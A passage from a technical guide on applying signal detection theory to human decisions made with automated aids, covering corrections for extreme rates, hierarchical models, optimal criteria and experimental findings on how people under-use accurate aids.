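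The two equations also allow a reanalysis of Peters and Scharlau's results. The average of the two d' values estimates a person's own d', and half the difference between them estimates the gap between the criteria. This gives an own d' of 1.37 and a gap of 1.09. So the participants probably discriminated no worse with advice than without it, and may have done better because they were sorting the same images for a second time. These estimates are approximate because they use group averages and because the accuracy of the advice fell as low as 45% in the middle of the session.

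Aids that mark a location raise a similar problem. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had students search mammograms with an aid that drew a box around suspicious areas. Kunar calculated d' and c separately for images with a correct box, a misplaced box and no box. But a person who sees a box does not yet know whether it is in the right place. To estimate the criterion after each output, an analyst would combine all the images with a box (80 with cancer and 225 without) and compare them with all the images without one (20 with cancer and 675 without).

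### Hit and false-alarm rates of 0 or 1

Splitting the data leaves some groups very small. A person who catches all three of the signals that the aid missed has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Analysts use two main corrections. The replacement rule, or 1/(2N) rule, changes a rate of 0 to 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate, and leaves other rates alone. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), whether or not any rate is extreme:

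H = (hits + 0.5) / (signals + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (noise cases + 1)

Three hits out of three then give a hit rate of 3.5/4, or 0.875.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of true d', criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and on average it always underestimated d', whereas the replacement rule could err in either direction. For example, with a true d' of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the average estimate was 3.12 under the replacement rule and 2.98 under the log-linear rule. The log-linear rule is the better default because a bias is easier to allow for when its direction is known. The analyst should apply it to every group, including the baseline.

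Neither rule removes the bias, and Hautus found that it grew as the criterion moved away from neutral. This matters for decision aids because a good user has a strongly liberal criterion after one output and a strongly conservative one after the other. For a person with a d' of 2 who judges four signals that the aid missed and 46 noise cases that it cleared, the log-linear rule gives an average d' estimate of 1.94 if the criterion is 0.55, but 1.87 if it is 1.2. A person who makes more use of the aid therefore appears slightly less sensitive, purely because of the correction.

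The replacement rule can produce a larger artefact when the groups differ in size. *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant* used this rule in an experiment with many valid cues and few invalid ones. The highest possible d' was 3.18 after valid cues but only 1.93 after invalid ones. These limits correspond to nine signals and nine noise cases after valid cues and three of each after invalid ones. A participant who made no mistakes would therefore have appeared much less sensitive after invalid cues. Studies of decision aids, including *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, still use the rule.

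Confidence ratings reduce the need for corrections. Hautus points out that ratings give several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates per person, and that analysts can usually merge neighbouring ratings until no rate is 0 or 1. Ratings also allow analysts to use d_a, a measure of sensitivity that does not assume the signal and noise distributions have equal spread. But d_a requires an estimate of the ratio of the two spreads, and that estimate is unreliable when data are scarce. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* reports simulations in which d_a produced too many false positives when 100 people completed only 64 trials each. An aid will usually fail in too few cases to estimate the ratio reliably for each person.

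### How many aid failures an analyst needs

Accurate aids make few mistakes, so they provide little data on how people respond to those mistakes. In Bartlett and McCarley's aided block, a person judged about 50 signals, and the 93% aid missed three or four of them. With four misses, the hit rate after silence can take only five values, and a single response can change d' by more than half a unit. If many people with a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0.55 completed such a block, their estimated d' after silence would have a standard deviation of about 0.64, and about two-thirds of them would score between 1.3 and 2.6. An analyst could easily mistake these chance differences for differences in vigilance.

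Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, gives a standard approximation for the uncertainty of a single d':

variance of d' ≈ H(1 − H) / [signals × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [noise cases × φ(z(F))²]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the first screener's unframed bags, d' has a standard error of 0.15 and an interval of about 1.7 to 2.3, compared with about 1.9 to 2.1 for the unaided baseline. Although there are 1,000 unframed bags, about four-fifths of the variance of their d' comes from the 100 that hold weapons. The difference in d' between unframed bags and the baseline has a margin of ±0.32, so even 2,000 aided cases would not be enough to reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 2.0 to 1.8.

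Miller found the formula quite accurate with at least 50–100 trials per condition. An analyst who wants 50 signals that the aid fails to report needs 500 signals in total if the aid reports 90% of them, about 700 if it reports 93%, and 5,000 if it reports 99%. Kunar's participants judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition, in sessions of about two hours, but saw only 20 cancers without a box. Making the aid fail more often would provide more unreported signals, but people adjust their criteria to an aid's accuracy, so the results would describe how people use a less accurate aid.

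Unequal numbers of trials can also bias the comparison. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments with two groups of people whose true d' was 2.56. One group judged 20 signals and 20 noise cases each, and the other judged 80 of each. A standard test should have found the group with fewer trials significantly more sensitive in 2.5% of experiments, but it did so in 8.8%. The same risk arises when an analyst compares a few aid failures with a large baseline. The analyst can check for this bias by drawing random subsets of the baseline with as many signals and noise cases as the aided group, and calculating d' from those. *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) reports from further simulations that the number of participants, the variation among them and the difficulty of the task can also distort estimates of d'.

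### Combining people

Calculating a single d' from everyone's combined counts gives the wrong answer when people use different criteria, so it is not a reliable remedy when each person sees only four aid failures. Suppose two screeners both have a d' of 2. One ignores the aid and keeps a criterion of 0 for unframed bags, while the other raises the criterion to 1.1. Their hit rates are 84% and 46%, and their false-alarm rates are 16% and 2%. The averages, 65% and 9%, give a d' of 1.74.

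In the unaided baseline, where both screeners have a criterion of 0, the same calculation gives the correct value of 2.0. Pooling therefore makes sensitivity appear to fall when the aid is introduced, because people differ in how far they move their criteria. Calculating d' for each person and averaging the results avoids this problem, but each estimate again relies on a small sample. Averaging also gives a person with two aid failures as much weight as a person with six.

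A hierarchical model gives each person their own d' and criteria, and assumes that these values come from normal distributions across the group. It estimates the individual and group values together, pulling uncertain estimates towards the group average and leaving those based on plenty of data mostly unchanged. *Assessing cognitive dysfunction in Parkinson's disease* recommends this approach for large groups with few trials per person, which is the usual situation with aid failures. Most such models are Bayesian, meaning they start from a rough prior range for each quantity and narrow it with the data. A model that works directly on the counts needs no correction for rates of 0 or 1, because it never applies z to an observed rate.

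The model improves knowledge of the group more than of any individual. For a screener with three aid failures, the estimated d' after silence will mostly reflect how other screeners behave, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether that screener needs retraining.

Peters and Scharlau chose a hierarchical model because they had far fewer trials with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the model gives wider intervals when there are fewer trials. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, used a hierarchical model to reanalyse data from people who compared faces with help from a recognition system. Bartlett and McCarley's estimated group averages of −0.54 and +0.60 also come from a hierarchical model, with 95% intervals of −0.70 to −0.39 and 0.45 to 0.76. These intervals are narrow enough to be useful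 even though each person saw only a few aid failures.

Bartlett and McCarley's model assumed that each person had the same sensitivity with and without the aid. This helps in estimating the criteria, because the unaided trials supply most of the information about d'. But it also means that the fit cannot show whether the aid changed anyone's sensitivity. Testing for such a change requires letting d' vary between the baseline, alarms and silence, which widens the intervals.

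A probit regression, which predicts yes-or-no answers on the z scale, can do this with one row of data per case:

z(probability of answering "signal") = −c + d' × x

Here x is +0.5 for a signal and −0.5 for noise. Adding a term for the aid's output lets c differ between outputs, and adding the product of that term and x lets d' differ as well. Further terms allow for differences between people and between cases. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* used a regression of this kind to compare its two forms of automation. Its model let people differ in criterion but not in sensitivity, which is risky if some people stop looking carefully and others don't. *The bhsdtr package* (Paulewicz and Blaut, 2020) describes a free R package that fits hierarchical models in which both d' and the criteria can depend on such predictors. The package also accepts confidence ratings and can treat people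 and cases as separate sources of variation.

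## Working out the best possible use of an aid

The screener with criteria of −0.55 and +0.55 missed 33 of the 100 weapons that the aid failed to report, about twice as many as without the aid. To judge whether 33 is too many, an analyst needs to know how many an ideal decision-maker with the same d' would miss. The optimal benchmark is the best performance that a person of given sensitivity could reach with a given aid. It depends on the person's unaided d', the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, the prevalence of signals, and the payoffs for right and wrong answers.

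### The best criterion after each output

A person should answer "signal" whenever that answer has the higher expected value. If a signal is present, answering "signal" instead of "noise" earns the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If only noise is present, it gives up the value of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false alarm. Peh and colleagues combine the four payoffs in a single ratio, which Meyer and Kuchar call U:

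U = (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)

Costs are positive numbers here, so U is below 1 when misses are the more serious error. "Signal" is the better answer if the odds of a signal, given everything the person knows, exceed U. By Bayes' theorem, those odds are the likelihood ratio of the person's own evidence multiplied by the odds of a signal given the aid's output. The best cutoff, as a likelihood ratio, is therefore

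optimal beta = U × P(noise | output) / P(signal | output)

Applying Bayes' theorem again separates prevalence from the aid's accuracy. The odds of noise given an output are the overall odds of noise, multiplied by how often the aid gives that output for noise and divided by how often it gives it for a signal. With H and F as the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, taking logarithms gives

ln(beta) after an alarm = ln(U) + ln(odds of noise) + ln(F / H)

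ln(beta) after silence = ln(U) + ln(odds of noise) + ln[(1 − F) / (1 − H)]

Dividing each result by the person's d' gives the optimal c. Payoffs and prevalence contribute the same amount to both lines, so they move both criteria together. They disappear when one line is subtracted from the other:

optimal difference in ln(beta) = ln(F / H) − ln[(1 − F) / (1 − H)]

The optimal difference in ln(beta) therefore depends only on the aid's two rates. The optimal difference in c also depends on the person, because it is the difference in ln(beta) divided by the person's d'. Douer and Meyer gave people an aid that was right on 87% of signals and 87% of noise cases, for which the optimal difference in ln(beta) is 3.9. Participants with a d' of 1 should have kept their two cutoffs 3.9 standard deviations apart, and those with a d' of 2.3 should have kept them 1.7 apart. The gap is wider when d' is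 low because a person whose own evidence is weak needs an extreme observation to justify overruling the aid.

The two shifts from the unaided criterion can differ in size. In Meyer and Kuchar's worked example, the person and the aid both have a d' of 1, signals and noise are equally common, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The best unaided criterion is −0.69. The aid is set liberally, so it catches 79% of signals but also raises an alarm on 42% of noise cases. The person should move to −1.32 after an alarm, a shift of 0.63, and to +0.31 after silence, a shift of 1.01. When an aid raises many false alarms, its silence is stronger evidence than its alarms, so the ideal user adjusts more to silence (reliance) than to an alarm (compliance).

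### The running example at its best

If half the bags hold a weapon and both errors are equally bad, U and the odds of noise are both 1, so their logarithms are 0. For the aid that is right on 90% of signals and 90% of noise cases, ln(beta) should be ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, when the aid draws a frame and +2.20 when it doesn't. With a d' of 2, the optimal criteria are −1.10 and +1.10. The screener with criteria of ±0.55 shifts the criterion half as far as an ideal user would.

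| | Ignores the aid | Shifts half as far | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| c for framed bags | 0 | −0.55 | −1.10 |
| c for unframed bags | 0 | +0.55 | +1.10 |
| All weapons missed, of 1,000 | 159 | 88 | 70 |
| All harmless bags stopped, of 1,000 | 159 | 88 | 70 |
| Omission errors, of 100 unreported weapons | 16 | 33 | 54 |
| Commission errors, of 100 wrongly framed bags | 16 | 33 | 54 |
| Team sensitivity | 2.00 | 2.71 | 2.95 |

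The ideal user makes the fewest errors overall but misses 54% of the weapons that the aid fails to report, while a screener who ignores the aid misses 16% of them. This happens because nobody can tell in advance which unframed bags contain weapons. If the ideal user went back to a criterion of 0 for unframed bags, they would catch 38 more of the unreported weapons but would also stop 127 more of the 900 harmless bags that the aid had cleared.

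Investigators can easily mistake such omissions for misuse of the aid, because they usually start from the weapons that got through. When a screener uses the aid well, most of those weapons are ones the software failed to frame, so the misses look like blind trust in the aid. The ideal user misses 70 weapons, 54 of which the software failed to frame. A screener who ignores the aid misses 159, and the software failed to frame 16 of them.

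The benchmark also depends on the person's sensitivity. The less attentive screener in the previous section, whose d' had fallen to 1.5, missed 74 of the 100 unreported weapons. That is well above 54, but an ideal user with a d' of 1.5 would miss 76. The screener therefore relies on the aid about as much as they should, given their lower sensitivity. The problem is the fall in d', and telling them to trust the software less would add errors.

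### The criterion-shift ratio

Meyer and Kuchar measure how much weight a person gives to an aid by dividing the observed difference in ln(beta) by the optimal one:

criterion-shift ratio = [ln(beta) after alarm − ln(beta) after silence] / optimal difference

A ratio of 0 means the person ignores the aid, 1 means they give it the right weight, and a ratio above 1 means they give it too much. For the screener with a d' of 2 and criteria of ±0.55, ln(beta) is −1.1 after a frame and +1.1 after silence. The difference is −2.2, and dividing it by the optimal difference of −4.39 gives a ratio of 0.50.

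The analyst should calculate each ln(beta) from the person's d' with the aid, not the baseline d'. The less attentive screener had criteria of −1.4 and +1.4. With the aided d' of 1.5, the difference in ln(beta) is −4.2 and the ratio is 0.96. With the baseline d' of 2, the ratio would be 1.27, and the analyst would mistake a loss of sensitivity for excessive trust.

A single ratio can also hide which output the person responds to. The screener who trusts only silence and the one who trusts only frames both have a ratio of 0.46. An analyst should therefore report compliance and reliance alongside the ratio, each with its optimum (1.10 for both in this example).

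The ratio becomes unstable when an aid is barely better than chance. If an aid is right on 55% of signals and 55% of noise cases, the optimal difference is only 0.40, so a small sampling error in the observed difference can move the ratio from 0 to 1. For a perfect aid, the optimal difference is infinite, so any finite observed difference gives a ratio of 0.

### Rare signals and costly misses

In most real tasks, signals are rare and misses have serious consequences. These conditions push the criterion in opposite directions and can cancel out. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, 40% of the items were defective, so the odds of noise were 1.5. Participants gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one, so U was 2/3. The product of the odds and U is 1, so an unaided participant should have used a neutral criterion.

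Suppose now that only 1% of bags hold a weapon, with the same screener and aid as before. The odds of noise rise to 99. The table shows the best criteria if both errors are equally bad, and if missing a weapon is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary search (U = 1/200).

| Conditions | Best c without the aid | Best c for framed bags | Best c for unframed bags | Weapons missed without the aid | Unreported weapons missed with the aid |
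|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% weapons, equal costs | 0 | −1.10 | +1.10 | 16% | 54% |
| 1% weapons, equal costs | +2.30 | +1.20 | +3.40 | 90% | 99% |
| 1% weapons, a miss 200 times as costly | −0.35 | −1.45 | +0.75 | 9% | 40% |

The distance between the two criteria is 2.20 in every row, but the ideal user's omission rate ranges from 40% to 99%. An analyst who wants to compare a screener's omissions with the optimum therefore has to specify prevalence and costs. The criterion-shift ratio requires neither, so it is more useful when an organisation cannot assign a cost to a missed weapon.

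The aid is well worth having, even though the ideal user in the last row misses 40% of the weapons the aid fails to report, more than four times the unaided rate. In 100,000 bags, 1,000 of them with a weapon, the unaided screener would miss 88 weapons and stop about 25,600 harmless bags. The ideal user of the aid would miss 46 and stop about 10,300, which reduces the total cost by more than half.

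When signals are rare, a positive judgement from a person or an aid alone may not justify action, but positive judgements from both may. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means the probability of disease is only 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment.

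### Other benchmarks

The optimal contingent criteria are one of several standards for judging how well a person performs with an aid. Bartlett and McCarley compared their participants with seven models of joint decision-making, which can all be calculated from the separate performance of the person and the aid. In the table, d'H and d'A are the sensitivities of the human and the aid, and R is the aid's accuracy. Where the table gives a formula only for the team's hit rate, the formula for the false-alarm rate is the same with F in place of H. All values are for the running example, with 1,000 weapons, 1,000 harmless bags and equal costs.

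| Rule | Formula | Team sensitivity | Errors in 2,000 bags | Unreported weapons missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | √(d'H² + d'A²) | 3.25 | 104 | 36 |
| Uniform weighting | (d'H + d'A) / √2 | 3.23 | 107 | 31 |
| Optimal contingent criteria | Mixture equations with the optimal c | 2.95 | 140 | 54 |
| Both must say "no" | 1 − [1 − H(person)] × [1 − H(aid)] | 2.85 | 259 | 16 |
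| Better detector alone | The larger of d'H and d'A | 2.56 | 200 | 100 |
| Probability matching | R × H(aid) + (1 − R) × H(person) | 2.50 | 212 | 92 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 × [H(person) + H(aid)] | 2.26 | 259 | 58 |

Optimal weighting requires an aid that shows how strong its evidence is, rather than just a frame or no frame. The person averages their own evidence with the aid's, weighting each in proportion to its sensitivity. Reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or a no lowers the combined sensitivity from 3.25 to 2.95. The loss matters most for weapons the aid fails to report. The ideal user misses 36% of these when the aid shows how close it came to raising an alarm, and 54% when it does not.

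Uniform weighting gives both sources the same weight. It loses almost no sensitivity here because the screener and the aid have similar sensitivities. If they had d' values of 1 and 4, uniform weighting would give a combined d' of 3.54, which is worse than using the better detector alone.

If both the screener and the software must say "no" for a bag to pass, the team stops any bag that either one flags. This rule gives a high team sensitivity of 2.85, but when misses and false alarms are equally serious, it leads to as many errors as flipping a coin whenever the two disagree. It produces 16 misses and 243 false alarms because the combined criterion is very liberal. The rule suits tasks in which misses are much more serious than false alarms. High team sensitivity therefore does not guarantee good decisions unless the criterion also reflects how serious each type of error is.

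The last three rules in the table involve deference, which means giving the aid's answer on some cases without weighing one's own evidence. A person who follows the better-detector rule defers on every case if the aid is more sensitive than they are, and on none if it is less sensitive. Someone who matches probabilities defers to a 90% accurate aid on 90% of cases, and someone who flips a coin accepts the aid's answer in half of all disagreements. These rules help predict what ordinary users might achieve. Bartlett and McCarley's participants came closest to the sensitivity predicted by probability matching, while the simulated baggage screeners in *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* came closest to that predicted by the coin flip.

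### An approximation for the best team sensitivity

Meyer and Kuchar offer a formula that avoids calculating criteria:

best team sensitivity ≈ √(d'H² + d'A² − 0.3 × d'H × d'A)

The approximation is the formula for optimal weighting with a deduction for the information lost in a yes-or-no output. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best team sensitivity for many combinations of d'H and d'A, choosing the aid's cutoff to suit each pair, and fitted the formula to the results. With the best-fitting coefficient, 0.3024, the formula accounted for 99.7% of the variance. With the coefficient rounded to 0.3, it correlated with the calculated values at 0.998.

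For the running example, the formula gives 3.01 instead of the exact 2.95. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* points out that the formula is less accurate when the aid's cutoff is badly set, because it assumes the best possible cutoff. Suppose the same software had a stricter cutoff and framed only 78% of weapons and 4% of harmless bags. Its d' would still be 2.56 and the formula would still give 3.01, but the best team sensitivity would be 2.85 at 50% prevalence with misses and false alarms weighted equally. If the aid's hit and false-alarm rates are known, the exact calculation is safer.

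Douer and Meyer print the formula with both sensitivities squared in the last term. That version would give 1.64 here, less than either detector achieves alone, so analysts should use a source that prints it correctly.

### When the pair does worse than its better member

The largest gains come from pairing a person and an aid of similar sensitivity. If both have a d' of 1, Meyer and Kuchar put the best team sensitivity at about 1.3. If the person's d' is still 1, the best is about 1.08 with an aid whose d' is 0.5, and about 2.06 with an aid whose d' is 2. When the two differ widely, the weaker one can add very little, so the loss from even a moderate mistake in weighting them can exceed the gain from pairing them.

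Giving a weak aid too much weight can make performance worse than having no aid. Suppose the screener with a d' of 2 gets software with a d' of 1, which is right on 69% of weapons and 69% of harmless bags. The optimal criteria are about −0.40 and +0.40, and they raise team sensitivity only to 2.16. If the screener treats the software as 90% accurate and uses criteria of −1.10 and +1.10, team sensitivity falls to 1.84, below the screener's unaided 2. Giving a weak aid too little weight does not cause this harm, because performance only moves back towards the unaided level.

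With a strong aid, the danger is that the screener gives it too little weight. Software that is right on 99% of weapons and 99% of harmless bags has a d' of 4.65, and the same screener could raise this only to 4.69. If the screener shifts half as far as the optimum, the pair's d' falls to 4.06, and they miss 21 weapons in 1,000, compared with 10 for the software alone. With the 90% aid, the same half-sized shift still left the pair ahead of the software. This is why *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* describes people's tendency to underuse aids as more appropriate when the aid is unreliable.

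Meyer and Kuchar conclude that, for each combination of sensitivities, a person and an aid together outperform either alone only within a limited range of trust. In the running example, the range begins at a criterion-shift ratio of roughly 0.36. Below that, the software would do better alone. Above 1, the pair's sensitivity declines towards the software's 2.56 but does not fall below it. An analyst can calculate this range before an aid goes into use and judge whether its users are likely to stay within it.

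### What the benchmark assumes

The benchmark treats the errors of the person and the aid as independent once the state of the world is known. In practice, a cluttered bag may confuse both the screener and the software. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives a formula for teams of any size that allows for correlated evidence. For two detectors with a correlation of r within each state, it reduces to

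best sensitivity with continuous evidence = √[(d'H² + d'A² − 2r × d'H × d'A) / (1 − r²)]

A correlation of r = 0.5 lowers the team's sensitivity under optimal weighting from 3.25 to 2.69. For the yes-or-no aid, the best team sensitivity falls from 2.95 to about 2.6, hardly more than the software achieves alone. Omissions rise sharply because the weapons that the software misses are harder for the screener to detect too. A screener who ignores the aid would miss 44 of the 100 unreported weapons instead of 16, and the ideal user would miss about 88 instead of 54. An analyst who assumed independence could therefore wrongly conclude that an ideal user relies too heavily on the aid.

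Elvers and ElRif (1997) confirmed the loss of sensitivity experimentally in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. People monitored a system together with an alarm, and the pair became less sensitive as the information available to each became more correlated. By the formula, moderate positive correlations lower the best possible accuracy, while negative correlations raise it because each detector then tends to be right where the other is wrong. Sorkin's statement that the best accuracy falls as the correlation departs from zero is therefore true only of moderate positive correlations. Negative correlations are hard to produce. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the error correlations that a person and a model need to outperform either alone, and reports that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on real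 forecasting tasks. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had limited effect.

People may also overlook the correlation. Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates an uncertain quantity with an AI's help and treats the AI's information as new, although some of it repeats what the person already knows. This overlap makes the AI less useful even to an ideal user, but that user never does worse than without the AI. A person who counts the shared evidence twice can do worse, particularly if the AI is weak. For the yes-or-no aid in the running example, the same mistake would matter little, because a correlation of 0.5 moves the best criteria only from ±1.10 to about ±1.16.

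The payoffs must be the same for the person as for the organisation, and must not depend on the aid's output. If screeners fear misses more than their employer does, both criteria become more liberal. The screeners then make fewer omissions than the employer's benchmark predicts, but the criterion-shift ratio does not change. The ratio does change if a supervisor blames screeners more for missing a weapon that the software had framed. If such a miss is twice as bad for the screener as missing an unframed weapon, the screener's best difference in ln(beta) grows from 4.39 to 5.09. A screener who responds perfectly to these incentives would have a ratio of 1.16 on the standard benchmark and would appear to trust the software too much.

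The benchmark also assumes that the aid doesn't change the person's evidence. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment in which people seemed to have a different sensitivity when an alert was present, perhaps because they looked more carefully. If frames raised the screener's d' from 2 to 2.5 for framed bags, the best team sensitivity would be 3.11 instead of 2.95, so a screener could beat the original benchmark. If the lack of a frame made the screener less attentive and lowered d' to 1.5 for unframed bags, the best team sensitivity would be 2.83. The benchmark also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread in both states. Otherwise ln(beta) no longer equals c times d', and the benchmark can be too high or too low.

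The ideal user knows the prevalence of signals and the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. Bartlett and McCarley told participants that their aid was right 93% of the time, but screeners seldom receive such figures and may have few chances to learn them, since nobody tells them about most of the weapons they miss. The benchmark is therefore unreasonably high for them. An analyst can make a fairer comparison by recalculating the optimal criteria from the accuracy that the person was told, or could have inferred from feedback, and then applying those criteria to the aid's true rates.

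## How people's use of aids compares with the optimum

People helped by an accurate aid usually shift their criteria in the right direction, but much less than they should. Bartlett and McCarley measured this shortfall in the three dot-colour experiments that supplied realistic criteria for the running example. Participants played geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral. Telling orange images from blue ones was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The aid was 93% accurate, with a d' of 3 and no bias. Participants practised on 50 images alone and 50 with the aid before judging the 200 that counted, and they learned after each answer whether it was correct.

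The analysis included 36 people from each experiment. In the second experiment, the aid named only a colour. In the first and third, it also showed how strong its evidence was, but this made no detectable difference. Participants in the third experiment won five points for each correct answer and lost five for each wrong one.

The aid raised accuracy from about 84% to 90%, and d' by 0.54 on average (95% interval 0.40 to 0.67). Participants would have been right on 93% of images if they had copied the aid every time. Points did not clearly help, as d' rose by 0.58 with points and by 0.48 without them in the otherwise similar first experiment. The table compares the results with the seven benchmark rules.

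| Rule | Predicted minus observed aided d' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Uniform weighting | 0.92 | 0.80 to 1.03 |
| Optimal contingent criteria | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Both must say "no" | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.57 |
| Better detector alone | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Probability matching | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 | −0.38 to −0.16 |

The best criteria for these participants were −1.19 and +1.19, which are 2.38 apart. Their fitted criteria were −0.54 and +0.60, which are 1.14 apart, so their criterion-shift ratio was 1.14/2.38, or 0.48.

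A half-sized shift may not account for the whole loss. Someone with a d' of 2.2, roughly the participants' unaided average, would reach a team sensitivity of about 3.0 with those criteria, but the observed value was about 2.7. Differences between people and the correction for extreme rates probably explain part of the gap. Some participants may also have deferred to the aid on some images. Bartlett and McCarley fitted a model of such deference that matched the data as well as the contingent criterion model. They preferred the contingent criterion model because the deference model fitted best when people's rates of deference were spread evenly from never to always, which seemed implausible. Later papers, such as *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023), provided tests that can separate the two accounts.

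### Why probability matching predicts sensitivity but not criteria

Participants' criteria rule out probability matching as a description of what they did, even though the strategy's predicted d' was within 0.11 of the observed value. A person who copies the aid on 93% of images almost always agrees with it, whatever the image looks like. Bartlett and McCarley calculated that such a person's criteria would be about 4 apart. Participants' criteria, estimated in the same way, were only 1.3 apart.

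Probability matching and shifting the criterion too little produce similar sensitivity because they waste different information. A person who matches probabilities ignores their own evidence in nearly every case, while a person who shifts too little always uses it but gives the aid too little weight.

In the running example, a probability matcher and a screener who shifts half as far as the optimum have similar team sensitivities (2.50 and 2.71), but the matcher misses 92 of the 100 unreported weapons and the other screener misses only 33. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use probability matching for rough predictions of aided sensitivity, but a risk analyst who used the same rule to predict the omission rate could be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

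### The shortfall grows with the aid's accuracy

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley next varied the aid's accuracy. People worked alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved discrimination. Yet people's performance was close to the best possible with the 60% aid and far below the best possible with the 96% aid.

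This pattern would arise if people shifted their criteria by about the same amount however accurate the aid was. The table shows the results for a hypothetical screener with a d' of 2 who always uses criteria of −0.55 and +0.55, when half the bags contain weapons and misses and false alarms are equally bad.

| Aid accuracy | Best criteria | Best team sensitivity | Team sensitivity at ±0.55 | Shortfall |
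|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±0.20 | 2.04 | 1.93 | 0.11 |
| 85% | ±0.87 | 2.64 | 2.56 | 0.08 |
| 96% | ±1.59 | 3.66 | 2.93 | 0.73 |

With the 60% aid, the screener shifts the criterion too far but loses little accuracy, because even optimal use of that aid would help only slightly. With the 96% aid, the same shift is only a third of the optimal size.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked adults in the UK whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 more with a simulated facial recognition system's decisions to help them, while a control group worked alone throughout. The simulated system made its mistakes on the pairs that were hardest for a real system. Across five experiments, the control groups did not improve. Accurate systems raised d'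 by 0.71 to 1.28 standard deviations, but participants never matched the system's own performance.

The table shows results from three of the experiments. The last column was calculated by applying the optimal contingent criteria to the group averages, assuming that the person's errors and the system's errors are independent.

| System accuracy | Participants knew it | d' of system alone | Unaided d' | Aided d' | Best possible aided d' |
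|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Yes | 3.96 | 1.67 | 2.34 | 3.99 |
| 92.9% | Yes | 2.93 | 1.70 | 2.28 | 3.08 |
| 92.9% | No | 2.93 | 1.55 | 2.08 | 3.03 |
| 54.8% | Yes | 0.24 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| 54.8% | No | 0.24 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 1.58 |

Among participants who knew the system's accuracy, aided d' fell short of the optimum by about 0.1 with the least accurate system, 0.8 with the middle one and 1.65 with the most accurate. Aided d' was almost the same with the two more accurate systems, even though one made three times as many errors as the other.

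The group averages also allow a rough estimate of how far people shifted their criteria. If they changed only their criteria, and by equal amounts in both directions, a shift of about ±0.36 explains the improvement with both the 97.6% system and the 92.9% system. The optimal shifts were about ±2.2 and ±1.5 respectively, so the criterion-shift ratios were only about 0.16 and 0.24.

Results for individual pairs support this estimate. With the 97.6% system, accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points on pairs that the system judged correctly and fell by about 10 points on pairs that it got wrong, of which there were only four. A shift of ±0.36 predicts a rise of 9 points and a fall of 12. One modest shift can therefore explain why people overruled many correct decisions yet accepted some wrong ones.

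In the fifth experiment, Carragher and Hancock made one system fail only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly without help. Participants often let those mistakes stand, although they should have been easy to catch, and overruled correct decisions elsewhere. Bartlett and colleagues later compared the data from all five experiments with models of joint decision-making and found that performance came closest to the least efficient models they tested.

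*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports a similar result for people looking for a knife in coloured X-ray images with a 93% accurate aid. Three experiments varied when people received the aid's verdict, how certain they could be about the target and how common targets were. Performance was similar in all three. It was closest to the coin-flip rule and less efficient than it had been with coloured dots. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people combined their judgements with another person's much more efficiently than with those of an aid whose d' was 3.

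### Harder tasks call for larger shifts

The most recent of these experiments varied both task difficulty and the accuracy of the aid. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (online November 2025, in print June 2026) tested 127 people with and without a diagnostic aid, assigning each person one level of difficulty and one level of aid accuracy. Aided performance always fell short of the optimum, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most accurate and when the task was hardest. They conclude that people fail to depend more on an aid when it improves or when their own task becomes more demanding, and that they lose substantial accuracy as a result.

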